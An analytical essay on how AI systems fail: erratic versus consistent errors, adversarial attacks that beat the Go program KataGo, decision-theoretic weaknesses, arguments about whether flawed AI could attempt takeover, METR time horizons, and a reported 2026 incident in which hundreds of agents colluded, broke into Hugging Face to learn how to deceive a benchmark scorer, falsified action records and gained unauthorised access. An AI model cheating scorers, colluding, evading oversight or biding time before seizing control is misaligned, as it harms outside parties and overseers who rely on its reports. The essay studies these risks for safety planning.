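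Given this distinction, a model's time horizon and its error-incoherence can rise together, as they would if model B replaced model A. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, so it depends on how often the model succeeds, whereas error-incoherence describes the failures that remain. This helps answer an objection that several readers raised. Developers are trying hard to build agents that can work for longer without losing track of what they are doing, and they measure their progress by the time horizon. One commenter therefore found it absurd to suggest that such agents were becoming less coherent.

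Sohl-Dickstein adds that companies try to reduce the total number of errors but don't try to change the mix of consistent and erratic errors. That is true of deliberate effort, but training may still affect the mix. If a model succeeds in some of its attempts, reinforcement learning can reward those, but if it makes the same mistake every time, there may be no successful attempt to learn from.

### Would erratic failures be reassuring?

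Sohl-Dickstein thought RobertM's imaginary model would be good to have. If it ever pursued a goal its developers hadn't trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. Thousands of copies would be less likely to work together against people if each was making a different mistake.

David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, explained why this might matter to the many safety researchers who expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. His example was an agent in a computer game that learned to move right instead of pursuing a coin. Such an agent would fail competently, and in the same way each time. If capable systems turn out to fail mostly erratically, that would be some evidence against what these researchers expect. Johnston said a well-calibrated account would call the paper "extremely weak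 evidence" that far more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming.

That seems about right, because the tests would miss the most worrying kind of consistent failure. An AI might behave well until it has a chance to escape supervision, and then always take it. RobertM accused the paper of assuming that such systems won't exist. Sohl-Dickstein replied that their failures would count as bias, since they would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. He is right about the definition, but if the AI recognised a test and behaved well, the researchers would record only its occasional accidental mistakes and might conclude that its errors were mostly erratic.

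The measure is also hard to apply to open-ended work, because variation can be the best policy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and a novelist who asks for ten opening lines wants them to differ. Hägele and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with definite targets, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals.

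### What repetition can and cannot fix

If errors are mostly erratic, averaging several answers should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues tested this by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

Averaging 16 independent attempts by model B in the table would cut its variance from 0.04 to 0.0025, its total error from 0.05 to 0.0125, and its error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. Model A would benefit less. Its variance would fall from 0.05 to about 0.003, but its squared bias would stay at 0.20, so its total error would only fall from 0.25 to about 0.20.

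Averaging several attempts is easy for exam questions but often impossible for actions, because some, like sending an email or deleting a database, can't be undone. The researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. They suggest that larger reasoning budgets may work partly by letting a model correct itself. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, but found no clear pattern.

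Using a different company's model may not remove the bias either. Hägele and colleagues cite research finding that larger models' errors tend to be more correlated, even when different companies developed the models.

### When training teaches the wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues also separate two sources of bias. A model may consistently fall short of the objective that its developers trained it on, or the objective itself may differ from what they wanted:

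bias = bias from imperfect training + bias from the wrong objective

They believe their own tasks involved little mismatch between what training rewards and what developers want. The correct answer to a science question is what the developers want, and a program that passes its tests usually does what it should. But if raters reward flattery, a model trained perfectly on their ratings will flatter them every time.

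The researchers expect both variance and the bias from imperfect training to shrink as models become more capable. Neither change would fix a bad objective, and they worry that errors from a bad objective would then dominate. Suppose all of model B's squared bias of 0.01 comes from a flaw in its objective. If a successor has the same flaw but a variance of only 0.001, its total error is 0.011 and its error-incoherence is about 9%. The successor makes fewer mistakes, but nearly all of its remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the flawed objective.

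A rise in erratic failures today could therefore reverse later without contradicting the paper. In their blog post, the researchers illustrate the industrial accidents they expect with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. But they also recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success.

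### Running a vending machine

A single accident can't show whether a failure was consistent or erratic. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an AI coding tool that deleted a company's database, but someone would have to put the tool in the same situation many times to classify the error.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on a long job, running a simulated vending machine business. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but a run could go on for more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, yet every model had some runs that went badly wrong. A model might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or go off on a long tangent from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the filling of the model's context window,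 the text it can consider at once.

These failures were largely erratic, since the same model could succeed in one run and collapse in the next. But misunderstandings about deliveries were a recurring cause, so a developer could add a reminder to check whether the stock had arrived. Both models are now old, and their successors may break down less often. An owner with only one shop still couldn't average a bad run with the good ones.

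## Can a superhuman system have a weakness that people can exploit?

The models that ran vending machines failed without anybody trying to confuse them, but an opponent who studies a system can find the situations in which it fails and create them on purpose. In 2022, researchers did this to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained another program that beat it in 97% of games, and an amateur player then learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

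### How the attack worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills an opposing group's last liberty removes the whole group.

KataGo, a Go program created by the computer scientist David Wu, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions the search examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits.

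Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers only needed to give that network positions and observe its output, without seeing its internal workings. They started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

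The first adversary used a trick that only worked when KataGo used little or no search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass too early. After its last move, KataGo on average predicted that it would win by about 135 points, but it was one pass away from losing by about 86. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost every game.

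They then attacked the patched version. Adam Gleave, who led the project, recalls that they considered cancelling the training run but let it continue because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary began to win. Gleave's account is in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's summary on LessWrong.

The new adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often this estimate drops only one move before the capture.

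With 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, the Go program KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to an adversary trained to beat it. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. It defeats KataGo only by exploiting KataGo's particular weakness.

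Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

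### What KataGo failed to see

Wu gave a likely explanation in the comments on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, it may pass a running total from stone to stone. Suppose five stones in a line each add one liberty. The total reaches five at the end of the line and stops. A ring has no end, so the total can go round again and count the same liberties twice, which would make a nearly dead ring look safe.

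Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept their other important features, the misjudgement disappeared. He also estimated that large, dangerous rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a method that fails on them barely reduces performance in training.

For the same reason, KataGo's ordinary results could not reveal the weakness. If such rings occurred in one game in a thousand and KataGo lost all those games, its win rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But an opponent who can create a ring in nearly every game will win nearly every game. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

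More search makes KataGo harder to exploit but doesn't remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

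### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games started from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence further and tried two others. The researchers expected Go programs to be unusually easy to defend, because the programs are so strong, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and people can explain the trap to a novice. One new defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which distant points on the board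 can exchange information directly.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on examples, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on examples, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
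| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's defeat suggests that convolution is not the main cause of the weakness. The main cause could still be that rings were rare in the training games, since both programs learned by playing against themselves. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing against a copy of itself does little to push a program to explore unusual positions.

FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes a new "gift" attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the rules forbid it because the move would repeat an earlier position. This brings a group that the adversary had lost back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids.

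The ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but learning to defend against one didn't reliably help KataGo against the next. People can also still use the strategy. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows Pelrine beating the December 2023 version of KataGo, although it was limited to one visit per move.

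The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker won 81% of games against a program using 512 visits, but only 4% against one using 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

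*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a game-playing agent fails, without having to train an adversary. Such a method might help developers build more robust agents, but attackers could also use it.

### Could anyone have predicted the weakness?

Before the experiments, about half the people who gave Gleave their opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness. The other half thought such weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. The second group was right that they existed, but a person can't win a game just by knowing that.

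One commenter on the team's LessWrong post thought that people could have found the ring without a machine. If Go players listed 1,000 ideas for confusing the program, and 100 good players each tested one idea a week, they would finish in ten weeks. The writer gwern doubted this because strong Go programs had been freely available for about six years, and many players would have enjoyed finding a way to beat them. He also argued that people tend to look for faults in the same places, and that automated searches often find faults that every human reviewer has missed.

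Nobody reported the weakness for six years, which is fairly good evidence that unaided people would not have found it easily, though nobody had organised a search on that scale. Once a machine had found it, people could understand it, predict it and use it. What people can predict therefore depends on their tools, which matters for Yudkowsky's claim that people will be unable to predict a highly optimised agent's damaging errors. Anyone relying on that claim has to assume that even people with a copy of the system and a large computer could not find such an error.

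KataGo shows that outstanding results are poor evidence that a system has no predictable errors. In 2021, a Go player who had lost every game to KataGo could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that it made no mistakes a human could exploit. This does not refute Yudkowsky's claim, because KataGo falls under his exception for fixed algorithms.

### Would a general agent learn from losing?

KataGo's network doesn't change during or between matches, so the trap works as well in the thousandth game as in the first. KataGo also has no way to investigate why it keeps losing to a novice. A person who lost twice this way would start watching for rings of stones. A general agent might do the same, or it might write an ordinary program to count liberties, which is easy to do correctly by keeping a list of the points already counted.

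gwern expected AI systems that improve themselves to be harder to exploit for two reasons. They would regularly train new versions that were mostly immune to old attacks, and they wouldn't give an attacker a fixed copy to practise on. The Go experiments support the first reason only in part. Each repaired version of KataGo resisted the attacks it had trained on, but new attackers beat it. Those attackers, however, could practise against the repaired version for as long as they liked, so the experiments don't test the second reason. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defences that update during play, but they did not test any.

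Larger systems may also have fewer weaknesses. Based on research on image recognition, gwern speculated that Go programs might be about a thousand times too small to get rid of most of them. The experiments led Gleave to expect size to help less than he had thought.

An agent that learns from its losses has to lose at least once before it can correct a weakness. That does little harm in a board game, but elsewhere the first loss could be a company's savings. The agent would also have to identify the cause correctly. KataGo's developers knew exactly how it was losing, but it was still vulnerable to larger rings after more than a year of extra training.

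### Weaknesses in decision theory

KataGo misjudges a shape on a board. Two years before the attack, Stephen Casper suggested that an AI could have a similar weakness in how it reasons about its own choices. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposed that even a superintelligent system could hold a stable delusion about decision theory that leads it to make obviously bad choices when an adversary sets them up. He calls such a delusion an Achilles heel if it has four properties:

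- **Implantability:** design or training can introduce it.
- **Stability:** it remains in the system over time.
- **Impairment:** it causes failures in unusual situations.
- **Subtlety:** it does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

One of his examples is a game in which an agent that follows causal decision theory keeps losing money. Before each round, a reliable predictor works out which of two boxes the agent will choose, then puts a $1 charge in that box and $3 in the other. The agent can also refuse to play.

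A causal decision theorist reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If *p* is its credence that the $3 is in box A, then

expected value of A = 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

expected value of B = 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p*

These add up to 2, so whatever *p* is, at least one box seems to be worth $1 or more. The agent therefore plays, takes the box that seems better, and loses $1 because the predictor foresaw its choice. It then plays the next round for the same reason. If it chose a box by flipping a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, it would win $1 a round on average.

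The predictor is more realistic than it sounds, because someone with a copy of an AI system can often predict its choice by running the copy. KataGo's adversary used KataGo's own network in much the same way.

In Casper's second example, which doesn't need a predictor, an agent has to choose one of two sealed envelopes. It knows that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. After choosing, it can pay $1 to switch.

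Suppose the agent is unwilling to assign probabilities to the possible amounts without evidence. It might then reason that if its envelope contains *X*, the other contains 2*X* or *X*/2 with equal chance, so the other is worth

½ × 2*X* + ½ × *X*/2 = 1.25*X*

on average. Since *X* is at least $8, switching seems to gain at least $2, and the agent pays $1 to do it. The same argument then applies to the envelope it has just given up, so it pays to switch back, and can go on paying indefinitely.

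The mistake is assuming that the chances are equal whatever *X* is. Suppose the envelopes are equally likely to contain $8 and $16 or $16 and $32. An agent holding $8 would gain $8 by switching, and one holding $32 would lose $16. An agent holding $16 would either gain $16 or lose $8, with equal chance. These four cases are equally likely, so the gains and losses cancel out. Casper acknowledges that even an agent with this aversion might see that the envelopes are interchangeable and refuse to pay.

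### Could such a weakness be implanted, and would it last?

Casper suggests that training could implant both weaknesses. Developers could teach a system statistics from textbooks that avoid assigning probabilities without evidence, and reward it for solving problems in that style. They could encourage causal decision theory by showing it what its other options would have paid. In the earlier game with $1 million in a sealed box, an agent that learns only from its own winnings will find that leaving the $1,000 box pays better. If training also shows it what it would have won with the other choice, taking both boxes will always appear to pay $1,000 more. Developers might implant these weaknesses deliberately, to help them contain a dangerous system.

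He also gives reasons why the weaknesses might not last. A system that learns about its weakness, perhaps by reading his paper, may be able to correct it. This seems a serious problem for implanting a weakness in a language model, because its training text may well include discussions of the same puzzles. A system could also build a successor without the weakness, particularly if the weakness came from special training that the successor doesn't receive. Casper sees no special reason to expect an AI to follow one decision theory consistently, so a system that reasons badly about envelopes in one conversation might reason well in the next.

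Casper's paper reports no experiments. KataGo shows that a very strong system can have a subtle and damaging weakness that survives repeated attempts to remove it, but KataGo plays only Go and can't reflect on its reasoning. The hypothesis still needs to be tested on a general system that can. Researchers could train one of Casper's delusions into a capable language model, check that its ordinary performance hadn't suffered, and then repeatedly put it in situations where the delusion makes it lose money. They could see whether the model detected the pattern, and whether the delusion survived further training or passed to another model that the first helped to train.

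## Would a flawed first human-level AI be less dangerous?

For years, KataGo played Go far better than any human but had a weakness that an amateur could exploit. The first human-level AI may have similar weaknesses, which might ruin any attempt it made to take control from people. Some people who discuss AI risk find this reassuring. They think a faulty system might well try to seize power but would be very unlikely to succeed.

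### Two thresholds

The argument depends on a gap between two levels of competence: the level an AI needs to escape its developers' control and begin an attack, and the higher level it needs to win against governments, armies and other AI systems. If the gap is large, developers will build many systems that can attempt a takeover before they build one that can complete it. The early attempts would fail visibly. By the time a system could win, people would have studied its predecessors and might have AI of their own to use against it.

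One reason to expect a wide gap is that developers correct an AI's faults only in the work they want it to do. A company whose AI runs a paperclip factory will correct its mistakes about wire and machinery, but probably not its mistakes about geopolitics. The AI would also have trouble practising a secret worldwide conspiracy. Go programs improved within months because they could play against themselves, whereas self-driving cars took much longer than people expected, partly because they have to cope with rare events. A conspiracy is more like driving, because it involves many unpredictable people and there are no records of successful conspiracies on that scale to train on. Reading might not make up for the lack of practice, just as an AI in a robot body could read every manual on backflips and still fall over on its first attempt.

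Critics reply that the gap may be narrow. Go programs took only months to get from beating some good players to beating the best. Developers also keep repairing their systems, so a version that works well enough to be useful may also work well enough to be dangerous. A system with general intelligence could also study geopolitics by itself, as an educated person can. This weakens the point about the paperclip factory but may not defeat it, since clever people can still find some subjects almost impossible to learn.

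More seriously, an AI that knows its own weaknesses can wait. Even psychopaths who don't care about the harm they cause often hold back until they are likely to get away with it. An AI could likewise avoid plans that required a skill it lacked, such as doing a backflip, or persuade people to train it in that skill, while it gained money and influence by being useful. The first visible attempt might then come from a system that had already reached the higher threshold.

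Waiting is risky for the AI as well, because its developers may replace it or a rival system may take control first, so it might gamble on poor odds. It might also fail to recognise its weaknesses. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost, and an AI that misjudged its political skill as badly would attack too early. Early failures would therefore give warning only if the first systems were flawed and either misjudged their flaws or were unable to wait.

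### Good engineers and bad strategists

Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, suggests that strategic ability might lag behind engineering ability. Developers can quickly test whether a machine works, but they may have to wait years to test a long-term strategy. Human judgement evolved over hundreds of thousands of years. There was less selection for engineering ability, because once one person invents the spear, everyone else can copy it. Lee compares engineering to mental arithmetic, which people find hard despite the brain's enormous computing power. We may be nearly as bad at engineering without knowing it, since every other animal is worse.

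Seth Herd, commenting on the post, agreed that AI might have "nasty blind spots" but doubted the explanation. He argued that people learn most of their wisdom from stories about others' successes and failures, and that an AI can study those stories too. Lee accepted this but replied that people mostly pass on surprising stories and leave out details that contradict their beliefs, so a reader already needs some judgement to learn much from them.

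Lee thinks a flawed AI could still be dangerous. If it could build self-replicating machines, a chatbot's grasp of strategy might be enough to take over the world. It could also make up for poor intuition by thinking for much longer than a person would. Its flaws could even cause the danger, if bad judgement led it to give the wrong goals to a second AI it had built to be a better strategist.

### How slips add up

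The number of steps in a plan affects how much a flawed system's errors matter. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one failure ruins it. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%

Now suppose the system notices and repairs nine slips in ten. The chance that a step goes wrong for good falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the plan works with a probability of

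0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 90%

The table extends this to longer plans and other rates of repair.

| Share of slips repaired | Chance that 100 steps succeed | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

A system that corrects nine in ten of its errors can attempt a plan ten times as long with about the same chance of success. For the 100-step plan, people would see the first attempt fail 63% of the time if the system corrected none of its errors, but only 10% if it corrected nine in ten. The argument for early warning therefore depends on both how often systems make errors and how well they recover from them.

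The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely at every step, which isn't true of systematic errors. A system that always misjudges one kind of situation will fail whenever its plan includes that situation, and may also miss the error when it checks its work. Some slips in a conspiracy also can't be repaired, because somebody has already noticed them.

### What time horizons measure

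METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the length of tasks that models can complete. The 2025 paper that introduced its method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this length was doubling about every seven months. Models seemed to improve mainly by becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which is the kind of recovery that matters most in the table above.

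METR times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives each task to a model six times. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% and 80% time horizons as the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The horizons describe how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since a model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

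If slips were equally likely at every moment, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

But failures depend heavily on the task. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. Trying again would not have helped much with the third it always failed, but an agent that knew which tasks those were might be able to plan around them, as the critics of the two-threshold argument suggest.

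Estimates for the most capable models are much less certain. METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated this model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

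As models fail fewer tasks, estimates of their time horizons also depend more on choices about the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier models. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Individual estimates could still change a lot, and GPT-5's rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to more than three hours.

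METR published newer results in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

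If the task length at which an AI could win were 100 times the length at which it would try, the gap would be nearly seven doublings, or about two years at this pace. A tenfold gap would last about one year. But nobody has measured either threshold, and equal multiples may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

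AI progress could also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, mostly because of help from AI. If that continued, a gap that would once have taken two years to cross might take about one.

### How much does skill vary?

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges. None of the tasks in METR's original paper involve other agents, and a mistake has severe consequences in very few of them. A takeover would involve millions of other agents, many of them trying to stop it, and one mistake could end it. Long time horizons on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a system could carry out a takeover.

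Success rates inside AI companies give some idea of how models do on less tidy work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on four-hour tasks. Part of this gap exists because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is larger than this difference can explain, and that it is growing.

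The company figures also suggest that the type of task matters more than its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of those tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. If their errors built up at a steady rate, an 80% success rate at 16 minutes would imply about 8% at three hours. The reported rate is far higher, so some short tasks must be hard for the agents and some long ones easy.

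TechRadar reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. They also struggled with research judgement and with planning experiments, and some work that looked complete contained mistakes that people had to correct.

METR's November results show a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check its answers. Knight Lee gave much the same reason for expecting AI systems to be good engineers and bad strategists.

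These results only partly support his prediction, because designing a useful test is different from outmanoeuvring an opponent. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came closer to testing strategy, since the agents that carried it out had to make their own plans and work together.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of an OpenAI experiment with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which the benchmark's creators had not intended. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents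 which OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They didn't use it because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which appeared before the investigation, gave the motive as stealing answers, which is how the attack looked at first.

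As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried the agents, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. The agents had inferred the check from a paper about the benchmark, so their mistake came more from ignorance than from bad reasoning. But better-informed agents would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. They would still have cheated, but without harming anyone outside OpenAI.

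The agents understood that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They thought their research into cheating would be useful to the group, and they tended to help their peers. Some volunteered, sometimes under pressure from other agents, for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but they did not investigate it.

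### Did the agents fail early and visibly?

In some ways the incident fits the two-threshold argument. The agents attempted something very ambitious and did not achieve it during the period the investigators studied. They never found a general way to fool the scorer. They duplicated each other's work, quarrelled over shared resources, and sometimes crashed their own runs. They were also oddly careless about hiding their reasoning. At least a fifth of those studied were interested in falsifying the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their written thoughts. These described their plans in detail, so the investigators could read what the agents were trying to do.

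However, the agents did break into a real company, so failing at their final aim did not make them harmless. Working together also made individual failures matter less. Suppose an agent has only a 5% chance of getting past some obstacle. If 100 agents try independently and the first to succeed tells the others how, the chance that they all get past it is more than 99%. Hägele and colleagues found that models fail more erratically on long tasks, and a group can overcome erratic failures in this way. It can't overcome a shared misconception the same way. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer seems to have survived tens of thousands of messages, perhaps because they all started from the same paper.

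There were signs of trouble before the July attack. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's account that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that a model had gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. After Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems. The two-threshold argument assumes that people will notice early failures and respond in time, but here the failures continued for about two months.

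People also had trouble working out what had happened. The agents' records were so long that the investigators had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and the copies were often biased in favor of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private project with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

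In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes that the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to help each other surprised her. She calls the attack a major warning and fears it may be the last clear one. She feels it is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full takeover. Within another six months, she expects, the most capable agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

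"More than halfway" is her impression, and nobody has a way to measure it. A commenter on the post suggested a milder explanation, that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped. This fits their interest in the scorer, but it doesn't explain why some gave up their own chances in order to help the group. Even if the explanation is true, it isn't very reassuring, because agents with an ordinary task and no wish for power would still have attacked a company.

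Cotra also points out that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and weren't trying very hard to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have been much more secretive if they had been worried about human investigators. This limits what we can learn from visible failures. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so flawed agents often do misbehave where people can see it. But such a list includes only the incidents somebody detected. The agents that altered their records in July left obvious traces in the cases investigators found, and more careful alterations would have been harder to find.

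## What should safety plans assume about AI errors?

Developers have to choose safeguards before they know how the first human-level systems will fail. A safeguard that works well against a careless system may do nothing against a careful one, so every plan depends on an assumption about the system's errors, even an unstated one.

| Assumption | What it protects against | What it costs if it is wrong |
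|---|---|---|
| The system will find the best way to reach its goal | A capable system that looks for gaps in the safeguards | Developers spend too little effort on blunders and badly chosen goals |
| The system will fail erratically | Accidents in long or difficult tasks | Repetition and voting leave a consistently wrong goal in place |
| Built-in limits will keep the system weak | Plans that need abilities the system lacks | People trust a system that has outgrown its limits |
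| Many narrow services can replace one general agent | A single system with broad goals and powers | The services work together in unplanned ways, or share the same errors |

### Planning for a near-perfect optimiser

A safety plan that could contain a perfect optimiser should also contain a system that pursues the same goal but sometimes chooses worse means. Developers who plan for the perfect optimiser therefore don't have to predict which mistakes the system will make. This fits Arbital's advice that predictions about advanced agents should not depict them as making specific, visible errors of coherence. A plan that works only if the AI overlooks an escape route could fail, because the AI may notice it.

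The main objection to planning for a perfect optimiser is that it misdirects effort. Hägele and colleagues argue that if capable AI is more likely to be erratic than to pursue the wrong goal single-mindedly, researchers should work relatively more on reward hacking and badly specified goals, and less on constraining a perfect optimiser. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that theorists developed the utility maximiser as an idealised human decision-maker, and that an intelligent system need not resemble one. But a worst case only has to be possible, so Drexler's objection affects how much effort developers should put into preparing for it more than whether they should consider it.

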